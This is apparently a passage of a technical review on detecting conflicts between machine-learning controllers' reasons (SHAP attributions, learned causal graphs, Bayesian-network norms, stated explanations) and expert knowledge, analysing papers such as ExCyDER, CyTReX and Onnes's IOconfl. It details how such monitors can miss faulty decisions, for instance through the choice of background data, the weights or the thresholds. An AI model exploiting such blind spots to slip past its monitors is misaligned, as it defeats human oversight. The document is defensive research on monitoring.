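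This answer converts easily into the expected reason that a low number of depots should count towards building a depot rather than barracks. The detector can compare that with the difference between the two actions' attributions. But the model can't also supply the attributions, because it explains what an action achieves rather than what caused the program to choose it. The explanation would be the same if the program had built a depot only because five minutes had passed.

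Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict a trained agent's next action. With linear regression, accuracy ranged from 94.7 percent in StarCraft to 56.9 percent for a simulated two-legged walker. The method can't handle the walker's continuous actions accurately, and the same limitation applies to a coolant valve. In a study with 120 people, those who saw the causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 at predicting the StarCraft agent's behaviour, against 8.5 for those who saw none. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly. The prediction scores don't show whether an agent is safe, since an engineer might perfectly predict what a dangerous controller will do.

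### Learning the graph from the controller's behaviour

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing a ready-made causal graph is a weakness of their approach. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) remove this need in *CausalXRL*. They also object that tying arrows to actions gives trivial results in games with many units, such as an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base they are attacking.

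CausalXRL replays a trained agent's games and records quantities such as the number of units of each type. For every ordered pair of variables, it fits a statistical model that predicts the change in one variable from the value of the other, the possible cause, while accounting for the remaining variables. It then compares the model's predictions when the possible cause is at its average and when it is one standard deviation higher. If at least 97.5 percent of the estimated differences have the same sign, the program draws an arrow from the possible cause to the other variable. With 14 variables, this took half a second, compared with 20.9 seconds for a standard method of causal discovery.

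Experts still choose the variables, and the method assumes they have left out nothing relevant. Zhang and colleagues also expect it to be hard to scale to the hundreds of variables a large plant would have.

In a simplified strategy game, the learned causal models predicted the agent's actions with 86.0 percent accuracy, compared with 80.3 percent for a decision tree. On the much easier task of balancing a pole, the decision tree was more accurate, at 94.1 percent compared with 91.4 percent. Eight experienced players also tried the system. They got all eight prediction questions right with the causal models and four out of eight with SHAP values. The study was too small for a statistical comparison, and the SHAP condition also let players look back at earlier states, so the explanation was not the only difference between the two conditions.

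Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates of the agent's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning. This makes them a poor source of expected reasons. If a reactor controller always cut the coolant at high temperatures, a graph learned from its records would include the fault as a normal relationship. Experts could find the fault in the graph and object, and the researchers plan to let them edit the graphs. CausalXRL includes elapsed time during training to avoid false links between things that merely happen at the same stage of a game, but hides it from the graphs of individual situations. This would make it harder for experts to spot a controller that acts according to elapsed time.

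### Gaps and disagreements

Writing a graph by hand takes one to two weeks for each field, according to Naagarajan and colleagues. They tried using a program to extract one from the equations for a building's heating and ventilation. 83 percent of the arrows it produced were correct, but it found only 45 percent of those it should have, and it missed conditional relationships. With this graph, their explanations lost only 3.3 percent of their accuracy, helped by other evidence such as the controller's own limits. A conflict detector may have no other evidence to make up for missing arrows.

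A missing arrow is especially hard to interpret. In a finished causal graph, it means that one variable has no direct effect on another, but in an unfinished one it may only mean that nobody has drawn the arrow yet. If a detector treated every gap in the extracted graph as "this input must not matter", it would flag more than half of the genuine relationships. If it ignored every gap, it would miss the 3 p.m. fault unless someone had written a rule about clocks. A detector should therefore be able to return "no expectation recorded" as a separate result, so that a lack of expert knowledge isn't reported as a pass.

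Ding and colleagues offer a useful way to record partial knowledge. They found that experts in manufacturing and electricity use both definite and presumable knowledge to diagnose faults. An "exact" explanation lists the changes in sensor data that a fault is certain to cause, while a "possible" explanation lists changes it causes with some probability. Even the changes in an exact explanation don't prove that the fault occurred, since another fault could produce them.

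Expected reasons could follow the same division. High temperature must raise the flow, so the detector should report a conflict if that influence is missing from the model's reasons. A recent change of raw material might also raise the flow, so the detector should allow that influence but not require it. A Bayesian network can assign probabilities to such possibilities.

Ding and colleagues also handle violations that no expert explanation covers, which occur when the constraint was too strict or the plant has produced a new pattern. Their program can add such a violation to a known fault's list of possible signs if it involves the same sensor or constraint as a sign already listed. This is sensible for diagnosing machines, and they suggest returning results to experts as well. It would be risky for judging a controller, because the controller's faulty reasons could become permitted just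 because they recur.

Experts may disagree about what to write down. When experts rated the accuracy of Naagarajan and colleagues' explanations, their agreement was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from some experts using the five-point scale more strictly than others, and they were judging finished explanations, not writing rules. Still, one engineer's domain model could flag proposals that another engineer's would pass. A cautious team would require only the directions on which everyone agrees and treat the disputed ones as possible.

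### When the graph comes from SHAP

Building the causal graph from a model's attributions would save scarce expert time. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this for mobile networks in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*. Their "conflicts" are between applications that affect the same measure of network performance. They simulated 1,000 episodes with varying bandwidth, transmit power, antennas and resource blocks, which are the units of radio capacity given to users. They trained a model to predict performance, ranked the four settings with SHAP, and drew causal arrows from the most influential ones. They then estimated the size of the effect along each arrow.

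Transmit power had an average SHAP value of 0.547 for throughput, the amount of data delivered per second. Resource blocks had 0.034 and bandwidth 0.016, so neither got an arrow. The researchers concede that this is counterintuitive and suggest that the large effect of power in their simulation masked the expected influence of the other two.

They then tested the estimated effects by replacing a setting with random numbers, adding an artificial common cause, and repeating the analysis on subsets of the data. The estimates passed all three checks, but the checks start from the arrows already in the graph, so they could not reveal that bandwidth was missing.

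Sharma and colleagues wanted to find settings that interfere with each other, and state that SHAP does not inherently capture causal relationships. If someone used their graph to judge a network controller's reasons, a controller that raised bandwidth to improve throughput would look wrong, while one that ignored bandwidth would look right. If the controller had learned from the same data, its attributions would probably agree with the graph, but that agreement would not be evidence that its reasons were correct. Onnes's objection to training a second model on the same process applies here, since SHAP adds no knowledge from outside the data.

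Attributions can still suggest which causal links to test. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews work that uses explanations to generate causal hypotheses, which scientists then test by experiment. To test the missing arrow, an operator could change the bandwidth on one cell, hold the other settings fixed and measure throughput. Operators can run fewer such experiments on a reactor, so more of its arrows have to come from the governing equations, as they did for the greenhouse.

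## Scoring disagreement between attributions and expert rules

Attributions and expected directions both have signs, so the simplest way to compare them is to add up the attribution that has the wrong sign. Let $K$ be its share of the total:

$$K = \frac{\sum_{i \in W} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, and $W$ is the set of inputs that push the action in the opposite direction to the one experts expect. $K$ is 0 when no input does this and 1 when all the influence comes from inputs in $W$. It is not a published measure, but it is simple enough to illustrate where such scores fail.

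### The coolant controller

Suppose the controller calculates its change in coolant flow, in percentage points, as

$$\Delta u = -0.6(T-80) - 0.1(P-60) + 0.5(C-15)$$

$T$ is the reactor temperature, $P$ is the electricity price and $C$ is the coolant temperature, and their averages are 80, 60 and 15. The engineers worked out from the causal model that the flow should rise with both temperatures, and they allow it to fall as electricity gets more expensive. The controller's only fault is therefore the minus sign in front of 0.6.

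Because the formula is linear, each input's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The table shows two moments, and the flow starts at 70 percent in both.

| | Hot reactor | Expensive electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | T = 90, P = 70, C = 17 | T = 78, P = 90, C = 15 |
| Attribution of reactor temperature | −6 (wrong sign) | +1.2 (wrong sign) |
| Attribution of electricity price | −1 | −3 |
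| Attribution of coolant temperature | +1 | 0 |
| K | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1.2/4.2 = 0.29 |
| Proposed flow | 64% | 68.2% |

When the reactor is hot, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises a flag, but an action check that only requires a flow of at least 40 percent lets the proposal through.

In another case, electricity is expensive and the reactor is 2 degrees cooler than average. The low temperature should lower the flow, but the controller uses it to raise the flow. This is the same fault as before, but price now supplies most of the attribution, so the score stays below the threshold. At that price, the fault goes undetected unless the reactor is more than 5 degrees from its average. This is a serious weakness because no sensible action check would stop the proposal either, since a small cut in flow is reasonable for a cool reactor.

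The result depends heavily on how the detector treats price. The engineers allow price to matter but don't require it, so it could reasonably be left out of the total. $K$ then rises to 0.86 for the hot reactor and to 1 for expensive electricity, and the detector flags both. But a controller driven almost entirely by price would then pass or fail based on the small share of attribution that goes to other inputs.

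A ratio also ignores the size of the attributions. If the reactor is at 80.1 degrees and the other inputs are average, the only attribution is −0.06 and $K$ is 1, although the flow hardly changes. The detector could instead flag a proposal when its wrong-signed attributions add up to more than one percentage point of flow. This rule would flag both proposals in the table but not this one.

The choice of background data also affects $K$. Suppose the designers use records from a hot week, when the reactor averaged 91 degrees. Temperature's attribution at 90 degrees is then +0.6 instead of −6. The sign is still wrong, because a cooler-than-average reactor should lower the flow, but $K$ falls from 0.75 to 0.23 and the flag disappears.

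Finally, every attribution can have the right sign even when the output is wrong. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) studies models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. One expert rule was that a model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. For an input with groundwater at 5.65 metres, a model predicted sliding with 91 percent confidence. SHAP gave +1.67 to the distance from the nearest free face (an open edge such as a riverbank), +0.61 to the strength of the shaking, +0.52 to the slope and −0.12 to the groundwater depth. An engineer would find all four directions reasonable, so $K$ is zero. The deep groundwater did lower the predicted risk, but by far too little. An action check that contains the groundwater rule would catch this error, so a check on reasons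 should run alongside action checks.

### Scores that use the model's own rules

ExCyDER, the system in which Popoola and colleagues compare a classifier's SHAP attributions with its own rules, combines three measures of agreement in a weighted sum:

$$\text{consistency} = w_1 \cdot \text{overlap} + w_2 \cdot \text{direction} + w_3 \cdot \text{coverage}$$

Overlap measures agreement about which inputs matter, direction measures agreement about which way they affect the output, and coverage is the fraction of the total attribution that goes to the shared inputs. The paper doesn't give the weights of these three components, so readers can't tell which one was responsible for the low average of 44.6 percent.

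If the classifier was as accurate as in earlier tests, at most about one of the 55 alerts below the threshold was wrong. When errors are this rare, even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms, but it shouldn't flag 45.5 percent of all alerts.

Rules and attributions may disagree so much partly because they measure different things. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations, distinguishes between how often a model uses an input to separate the classes and how far that input moves a prediction. For example, a rule might require the coolant temperature to be below 50 degrees. If it is nearly always below 50, the temperature appears in the rule but has almost no attribution, so the overlap falls even though nothing is wrong.

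Turning the attributions into rules would at least put them in the same form as the expert rules. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) do this for time series in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*. Their rules specify which range a measurement must be in, and when, for a prediction to hold. They then merge rules from several explanation methods, and this step could include rules written by experts. A conflict detector could use the common form but not the merging, which resolves the disagreements the detector needs to find.

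ExCyDER is fast, at an average of 14.5 milliseconds per explanation, so computing cost is not the obstacle. It also blends the consistency score into the confidence that an analyst sees:

$$\hat{p} = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) \cdot 100 \cdot \text{consistency}$$

Here $p$ is the classifier's confidence in percent. Popoola and colleagues found that blending changed the confidence by no more than 5 percent, and concluded that it preserved the classifier's reliability. But if the classifier was usually close to 100 percent confident, the average gap between confidence and consistency was about 55 points. Consistency could then have had at most about 9 percent of the weight, which is too little to do much harm or good.

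The same team developed the score further. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *CyTReX*, use a language model to turn each alert into a ranked list of possible attacks for an analyst to investigate. The rules now come from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier, and the paper does give the weights:

$$S = 0.45 \cdot \text{overlap} + 0.10 \cdot \text{direction} + 0.45 \cdot \text{coverage}$$

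Direction has a low weight because an attribution and a surrogate rule may point in different directions even when both identify the same relevant input. A low weight may be sensible for identifying suspicious-looking network traffic, but it would be bad for a controller. If the rules and attributions involve the same inputs but disagree about every direction, $S$ is still 0.90. The coolant controller's only fault is a wrong direction, so a detector with these weights would hardly register it.

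CyTReX then adjusts the classifier's confidence:

$$\text{adjusted confidence} = \text{confidence} \times (0.5 + 0.5V), \qquad V = \max(S,\ 0.5Q)$$

$Q$ is the quality of the surrogate, with a weight of 0.65 on how closely it imitates the classifier and 0.35 on how many rules it provides relative to the number of attributions compared. If the classifier is 99 percent confident, $Q$ is 0.8, and the surrogate's rules have nothing in common with the attributions, then $S$ is 0 and $V$ is 0.4. The adjusted confidence is still 69 percent, because it can never fall below half the original.

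$Q$ seems to work backwards for detecting conflicts. In this formula, a better surrogate raises the confidence when $S$ is low. But disagreement is much more worrying when the surrogate is accurate, because a poor surrogate's rules may not describe the classifier at all.

Popoola and colleagues also tested whether this evidence helped the language model to identify six kinds of attack. Its top-ranked answer was correct for four attacks without the attributions and rules, but for two with them, when it answered "cold restart" for five of the six. The test gives no evidence that the score helps, and only weak evidence that the score itself caused the drop, because each setup gave only one answer per attack and the language model was small.

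### Scores based on the frequencies engineers inspect

Attributions to raw vibration data can't be compared with expert knowledge, because engineers have no expectations about individual measurements in a signal of 16,000. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* solved this problem by mapping the attributions onto features that engineers do inspect.

In a bearing with a damaged outer ring, each ball causes a knock as it rolls over the defect. Engineers look for the rate of these knocks in the envelope spectrum, which shows the frequencies in the outline of the vibration. The researchers added a step before each trained network to rebuild the raw signal from this spectrum. Attribution methods could then credit individual frequencies without the networks being retrained.

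The set $E$ of expected frequencies includes everything within 2 percent of the calculated fault frequency or its harmonics, because real machines deviate slightly from the calculation. The two scores are

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}, \qquad \text{ratio} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{i \in E} \phi_i^2}{\sum_{i \notin E} \phi_i^2}$$

The ratio is in decibels, and zero means that expected and unexpected frequencies have equal weight. Suppose two expected frequencies have attributions of 4 and 3, and 50 others have 0.1 each. The share is 7/12, or 0.58, because the 50 small values add up to 5. The ratio is 17 decibels, because the squares of the small values add up to only 0.5, compared with 25 for the expected frequencies. Neither score uses the sign of an attribution, so both would miss the coolant controller's fault.

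The researchers trained three networks on artificially damaged bearings and tested them on genuine damage, then on genuine damage at a lower rotation speed.

| Network | Genuine faults found | Fault alarms that were correct | Faults found at new speed | Correct alarms at new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 95.6% | 98.8% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 81.4% | 99.1% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
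| Fully connected | 63.9% | 95.8% | 46.2% | 48.7% |

The scores on clearly visible faults rank the three networks in the same order as the number of genuine faults they found. The order by share of correct alarms is different, with the recurrent network slightly ahead. With only three networks, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. The results at the new speed add some support, because the fully connected network relied least on the expected frequencies there and about half of its alarms were wrong.

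These scores would work badly as a test of individual decisions, because all three networks scored much lower on faults that the traditional envelope method misses. On the training data, that method found 81.5 percent of the faults and each network found more than 99 percent. A monitor that flagged low scores would therefore flag many of the correct detections that make the networks worth using.

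Later work has refined the attributions more than the scores. *CS-SHAP* (2025) attributes a diagnosis to both the rate of the knocks and the frequencies at which the machine rings after each one, which helps to distinguish similar faults. According to *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), the frequencies that attribution methods highlight match known fault frequencies "in favorable cases". To avoid relying on such matches, that study trains the model to output a fault frequency and the position of the knocks with every diagnosis, so an engineer can check them directly.

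### A check on individual decisions

*Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working conflict detector. The paper's model predicts whether a lightpath, a signal's route through an optical network, will have acceptable quality, and the dangerous error is approving one that won't.

The detector inspects only the predictions about which the model is least certain. For each, it takes the four inputs with the largest SHAP values and applies two checks:

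- The physics check requires at least one of the four to be path length, number of fibre spans or modulation order (how densely the signal packs data). It also defers the decision if one of these is in the top fifth of its range in the training data and counts in favour of approval, since long paths and dense signals should make quality worse.
- The coherence check adds up the four SHAP values. The total must be positive for an approval and negative for a rejection.

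A decision that fails either check goes to a fallback, such as a human operator. Ayoub and colleagues compared this approach with deferring every uncertain prediction. The table shows the results when the detector inspected the least certain 5 percent of predictions.

| | Decisions no longer automated | Reduction in the rate of approving bad lightpaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, defer everything uncertain | 6.50% | 86.90% |
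| Dataset 1, check explanations | 0.86% | 89.67% |
| Dataset 2, defer everything uncertain | 5.06% | 78.92% |
| Dataset 2, check explanations | 1.81% | 80.94% |

The explanation checks stopped about as many bad approvals as deferring every uncertain case did, with far fewer deferrals. But they barely changed the rate of wrong rejections, which deferring every uncertain case nearly eliminated, so the detector seems to have deferred almost only approvals. A simpler rule, deferring every uncertain approval, would stop at least the same bad approvals without any explanations, though it might also defer more good ones. Ayoub and colleagues did not test this rule, so it is unknown how much the explanations contributed.

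The coherence check may even be an indirect version of that simpler rule. Suppose the average prediction is a 90 percent chance of good quality and the model narrowly approves a lightpath at 55 percent. SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average, so here they total −35 points. The four largest will usually have a negative total too, so the check defers the approval even if the model's reasons are sound. A narrow rejection at 45 percent passes because a negative total agrees with a rejection. If most lightpaths in the data were good, this would produce the pattern in the results.

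The study also didn't test the physics check separately. The coherence check uses no expert knowledge, so conflicts with physics may explain little or none of the improvement. Ayoub and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept.

### Choosing weights and thresholds

Popoola and colleagues describe CyTReX's weights as design parameters and leave other values to future work. *AnomalyJev* (2026), which scores explanations of defects in images, shows how to test such weights. The study varied its weights and measured how closely the resulting rankings agreed with human experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of images, agreement was 0.877 when the score weighted a defect's type and location equally. Unequal weights lowered this only to 0.872 or 0.868, but leaving out location lowered it to 0.747. On another set, leaving out location slightly improved agreement,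 from 0.759 to 0.768. The choice of components may therefore matter more than their exact weights, and the best choice can differ between datasets.

Agreement about rankings isn't enough for a monitor with a fixed threshold. If new weights lower every consistency score by a tenth, the ranking stays the same but more proposals fall below the threshold.

ExCyDER sets a threshold of 50 percent without justifying it, and the average alert does not meet that threshold. Ayoub and colleagues instead derive their limits from the training data, so one path in five counts as long whether or not its length causes problems. They also fix the share of decisions to inspect, which limits the operators' workload.

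Setting the threshold for $K$ from the controller's own records would be risky. If the detector flagged only the highest 5 percent of past scores, it would miss most of the coolant controller's faulty decisions, because high scores are normal for a controller that always has the wrong sign.

It would be better to base the threshold on a controller with good reasons. If the coolant controller's formula had +0.6 instead of −0.6, $K$ would be 0 for every reading. Any threshold above zero would then separate it from the faulty version, so 0.5 is more lenient than necessary. In practice, a sound controller will sometimes score above zero, because software estimates attributions from samples and expert rules have exceptions. Designers could measure how high its scores usually go and set the threshold just above that.

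For this, a monitor's designers need test cases in which they already know whether the reasons are good. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, offer a possible source. They give a controller for industrial air compressors hand-made and often extreme situations, such as different pressures with rising forecast demand, and check whether its responses are physically plausible. A monitor's designers could run similar situations through a sound controller and through copies with one sign deliberately reversed, then count how many of each controller's proposals the detector flags. They should choose the threshold on some of the situations and test it on the rest, because testing it on the situations used to choose it will make it look better than it is. None of the studies that proposed these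 scores ran such a test.

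## Measuring conflict with a Bayesian network

Someone has to choose a threshold for the scores described so far. A measure based on a Bayesian network has a natural dividing line at zero, because the network can be used to calculate both how likely a set of observations is and how likely it would be if the observations were unrelated.

### Jensen's conflict measure

Finn Jensen and colleagues introduced the measure in 1990. For observations $e_1$ to $e_t$, it is

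$$\text{confl}(e_1,\dots,e_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(e_1)\cdots\Pr(e_t)}{\Pr(e_1,\dots,e_t)}$$

The score is 0 if the observations are unrelated, negative if they occur together more often than unrelated observations would, and positive if they occur together less often.

Suppose a boiler's temperature is high in 1 percent of records, its pressure is high in 1 percent, and both are high in 0.9 percent. If the two were unrelated, both would be high in only 0.01 percent, so the score is log(0.0001/0.009), or −4.5 with natural logarithms. Low pressure occurs in 30 percent of records, but it coincides with high temperature in only 0.01 percent, so that combination scores log(0.003/0.0001), or +3.4. A monitor that flagged anything rare might flag both combinations, even though high pressure is expected when the temperature is high.

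### Alerts in a power plant

Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, applied the measure to a coal-fired power plant in a project with a Danish energy consortium. They had hoped to use the engineers' knowledge, but the engineers couldn't supply a causal structure and struggled to specify how faults would appear in the sensor data. Faults were also too rare to learn from. The researchers therefore trained a network only on normal operation, using 9,600 records of 87 simultaneous values each.

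They tested the measure on two faults and discussed the results with the engineers only afterwards. In one, the pipe that feeds coal into the plant clogged. The conflict was positive from observation 1,136 onwards, and the engineers placed the start of the fault between observations 1,100 and 1,144. In the other, a temperature sensor had failed before the data began, and the measure correctly indicated the failure.

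To trace an alert, the program removes readings one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduces the conflict, until the conflict falls below a threshold. For the clogged pipe, it picked out the sensor that measures water in the coal. The pipe had no sensor of its own, so the program could find only an indirect sign of the fault. For the failed sensor, it picked out four relevant values and two set-points, which are targets rather than measurements.

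A total below zero doesn't guarantee that all is well, because conflicts add up. If $X$ and $Y$ are two groups of readings, then

$$\text{confl}(\text{all readings}) = \text{confl}(X, Y) + \text{confl}(\text{within } X) + \text{confl}(\text{within } Y)$$

where $\text{confl}(X,Y)$ treats each group as a single observation. Suppose the readings within the groups agree strongly and score −20 and −15. A conflict of +10 between the groups then leaves a total of −25, and no alert. Nielsen and Jensen saw this effect in simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors, where the measure stayed negative even during large leaks. It did jump when large faults began, but they left a method for detecting such jumps to future work.

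### From normal behaviour to norms

The power plant's network describes what usually happens, but a network that supervises a decision model has to represent what the model ought to do. Onnes and colleagues call the first kind of network "descriptive" and the second "prescriptive". The two can coincide if everyone follows the rules, but a descriptive network will also learn common bad habits.

Suppose doctors at most hospitals prescribe a certain drug for an infection, but one hospital's protocol advises against it for patients with kidney disease. A network trained on prescriptions from all the hospitals would accept the drug for such a patient. A prescriptive network for this hospital would give the drug a low probability, because the numbers would come from the protocol and the experts who understand it.

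Kidney disease is a context variable. The network includes it, but the decision model might not receive it. The monitor sets the context variables to match the patient before it evaluates the recommendation, and every probability in the formulas below is conditional on that context. An absolute ban would be easier to write as a rule, but probabilities are more useful when a protocol allows exceptions or part of the context is unknown.

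### Conflict between inputs and output

If a monitor applied Jensen's measure to a decision model's inputs $i_1$ to $i_n$ and its output $o$, the result would include conflict among the inputs. That conflict may come from an unusual patient or a faulty sensor, and the decision model isn't responsible for either. Onnes and colleagues therefore subtract it. They call the result IOconfl:

$$\begin{aligned}
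\text{IOconfl}(o,i) &= \text{confl}(o,i_1,\dots,i_n) - \text{confl}(i_1,\dots,i_n)\\
&= \log\frac{\Pr(o)\Pr(i_1)\cdots\Pr(i_n)}{\Pr(o,i)} - \log\frac{\Pr(i_1)\cdots\Pr(i_n)}{\Pr(i)}\\
&= \log\frac{\Pr(o)\Pr(i)}{\Pr(o,i)}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $i$ stands for all the inputs together. Suppose two symptoms each occur in 30 percent of patients but occur together in only 2 percent. Their conflict is log(0.09/0.02), or +1.5. Together they raise the probability of a disease from 0.3 to 0.6, and the decision model diagnoses that disease. IOconfl is log(0.3/0.6), or −0.7, so the diagnosis fits the symptoms. Jensen's measure would give +0.8 and flag the diagnosis. The subtraction also prevents the opposite error, in which strong agreement among the inputs hides a bad output.

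Because $\Pr(o,i) = \Pr(i)\Pr(o \mid i)$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{IOconfl}(o,i) = \log\frac{\Pr(o)}{\Pr(o \mid i)}$$

The conflict measure is positive whenever the inputs make the output less likely. Onnes and colleagues question whether this is a good enough reason for a flag. For example, a patient's symptoms may make a common disease somewhat less likely and still leave it as the best diagnosis.

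### A threshold that depends on context

Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, derive a different threshold. They assume that the decision model returns the output with the highest probability according to its own calculations. If there are $r$ possible outputs, that probability must be at least $1/r$. If the prescriptive network gave the same probabilities, $\Pr(o \mid i)$ would also be at least $1/r$, so IOconfl could not exceed $\log(r\Pr(o))$. A higher value means that the network and the decision model disagree. The monitor therefore raises a flag when

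$$\log\frac{\Pr(o)}{\Pr(o \mid i)} > \log\bigl(r\Pr(o)\bigr)$$

Both sides contain $\Pr(o)$, which cancels and leaves

$$\Pr(o \mid i) < \frac{1}{r}$$

The threshold on IOconfl changes with the context, but the rule is equivalent to a fixed cut-off on one probability. The monitor doesn't need to calculate the conflict measure at all. With three possible diagnoses, the cut-off is 0.33, and the old and new thresholds can give opposite results:

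| | Common disease | Uncommon disease |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(o), before the symptoms | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Pr(o given i), after the symptoms | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| IOconfl | +0.41 | −0.22 |
| Threshold 0 | Flag | No flag |
| New threshold, log(3·Pr(o)) | +0.59 | −0.51 |
| Result with new threshold | No flag | Flag |

The symptoms count against the common disease, but it may still be the most likely diagnosis. They slightly favour the uncommon disease, but its probability is only 0.25. The other two diagnoses share the remaining 0.75, so at least one of them must be more likely.

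The new rule is better suited to judging an output, but it can be very lenient. The network's most likely output always has a probability of at least $1/r$, but less likely outputs can exceed $1/r$ too. With 20 possible diagnoses, the threshold is 5 percent, so the monitor would accept a diagnosis with a probability of 6 percent even if another had 90 percent. This problem disappears when there are only two possible outputs.

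Continuous actions, such as setting coolant flow, cause another difficulty because engineers would have to divide them into bands. Suppose there are three bands and the proposed one has a probability of 30 percent, so the monitor flags it. If the engineers split one of the other bands into three, $r$ rises to 5 and the cut-off falls to 20 percent. The proposal now passes, although its probability is still 30 percent.

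The cut-off also does not account for how serious a mistake would be. A hospital might want to question a dangerous treatment even at 60 percent. Onnes and colleagues accept that the choice of measure and threshold depends on how serious false alarms and missed warnings are.

### The heart-disease experiment

To compare the thresholds, Onnes and colleagues used CHILD, a Bayesian network built from the knowledge of specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It gives a preliminary diagnosis of heart disease in newborns from information reported by phone. The inputs were reports of grunting, carbon dioxide level, chest X-ray and thickening of the heart's left ventricle. The context was the baby's age and whether it had been deprived of oxygen at birth.

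The researchers simulated the decision model with the same network, but without the context variables. For each of the 40 possible combinations of inputs, the simulated model returned the most likely disease. The researchers then tested each combination and its diagnosis in six contexts, for a total of 240 configurations.

Jensen's measure with a threshold of 0 flagged 28 of them, IOconfl with a threshold of 0 flagged 12, and IOconfl with the new threshold flagged 5. In total, 38 configurations were flagged at least once, but only one was flagged by all three procedures.

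One set of reports led to a diagnosis of Fallot, a heart defect. Jensen's measure flagged it in all six contexts and IOconfl with a threshold of 0 flagged it in none, so the conflict must have been among the reports. With the new threshold, IOconfl flagged it only for the youngest babies who had been deprived of oxygen. For them, the reports didn't make Fallot less likely, but its probability was still below $1/r$. The method should make this kind of distinction, since the simulated model wasn't given the baby's age or oxygen history.

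The experiment shows that the procedures behave differently, but not which is more accurate. No one had labelled any of the diagnoses as unacceptable, and Onnes and colleagues note that a paediatric cardiologist would have to help judge them. Five flags could mean fewer false alarms than 28, or more missed errors. The counts also don't predict how often a hospital would see flags, because the experiment gave rare and common combinations of symptoms equal weight.

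The simulated decision model and its monitor also came from the same network, so any disagreement under the new threshold had to come from the context. A real model's probabilities would differ from the monitor's, so some flags would reflect those differences rather than local norms. CHILD models which diseases are likely, so the experiment also didn't test whether the method can enforce a hospital's protocol.

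### Right outputs for wrong reasons

IOconfl depends only on the inputs, the output and the context, so it can't distinguish a controller that raises the coolant flow because it is 3 p.m. from one that raises it because of the heat.

Onnes and colleagues suggest studying an attribution method in future work to explain which norm an output had violated. This method would explain the monitor's flag, not the decision model's choice.

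Designers could check the choice itself by adding a variable to the network for the main reason the explainer reports. Suppose the reactor is hot and the controller raises the flow. The engineers might assign a probability of 0.95 to temperature being the main reason, 0.04 to electricity price and 0.01 to the clock. If the explainer reported the clock, the network would show a conflict even though the action was correct.

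Unlike IOconfl, this hypothetical extension would need access to the decision model. It would also need far more expert judgement. If each of ten inputs can raise the output, lower it or barely affect it, there are 59,049 possible patterns of reasons, and the experts' probabilities for them may vary with the situation.

The network would also have to allow for unfaithful attributions. Nielsen and Jensen similarly note that sensor readings can differ from the true values. The true reason could be a hidden variable, with the attribution as an imperfect reading of it. If the explainer wrongly reported the clock in 10 percent of cases, the probability of that report would rise from 1 percent to about 11 percent. With three possible reasons, the $1/r$ rule would still flag every such report, including all those about sound decisions. Designers would need a new threshold, because the argument for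 $1/r$ assumes that the decision model returns its most likely output and does not cover reasons.

### Work since 2023

The group has since concentrated on building the networks, which Onnes and colleagues had described as their current research in a July 2023 presentation. *Extending Idioms for Bayesian Network Construction with Qualitative Constraints* (Onnes, Dastani and colleagues, 2025) is about reusable building blocks for small sets of variables. *Maximum entropy based quantification for probability elicitation* (Onnes and Renooij, 2026) presents a method that lets experts state constraints on probabilities and then calculates the single set of numbers that assumes nothing more. For example, if an expert says only that "raise the flow" should have a probability of at least 0.8, and there are two other actions, the method would give "raise the flow" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

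Renooij's *Publications* lists no conference paper on conflict detection after 2023. Renooij's *Projects* lists a doctoral project, begun in November 2025, on explanations for interpretable probabilistic models. Such explanations could help people understand a monitor built from a Bayesian network, but they wouldn't reveal the monitored system's reasons.

Outside the group, Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes using a Bayesian network to check facts that a language model extracts from documents. In an example about welfare benefits, the language model reports that an applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of regular income. The network gives this combination a low probability, so the system has the language model recheck the evidence about income. IOconfl would discard a conflict like this if the facts were inputs, but here the language model produced them,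 so the conflict may reveal its mistake. Leonelli reports no experiment and warns that a badly specified network would produce coherent but wrong reasoning. People might trust such reasoning more than a bare answer from a language model because it looks structured and open to audit.

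## Checking reasons that a model states in words

Leonelli's network checks facts that a language model extracts from documents. A language model can also write out its reasons, for example "The reactor is hot, so the coolant flow should rise". An engineer can read this more easily than a list of Shapley values, but it takes more work to check automatically. A detector has to split the explanation into claims, match each claim to an expert rule, determine whether the two agree, and combine the results. Simple versions of this check existed before today's language models.

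### Reasonableness monitors

In *Reasonableness Monitors*, Gilpin (2018) proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with. If it can't, either a part or the communication between parts has failed. In her PhD thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, the monitor around a car's vision system has no access to that system's internals. It checks a short description of what the system perceived against everyday knowledge.

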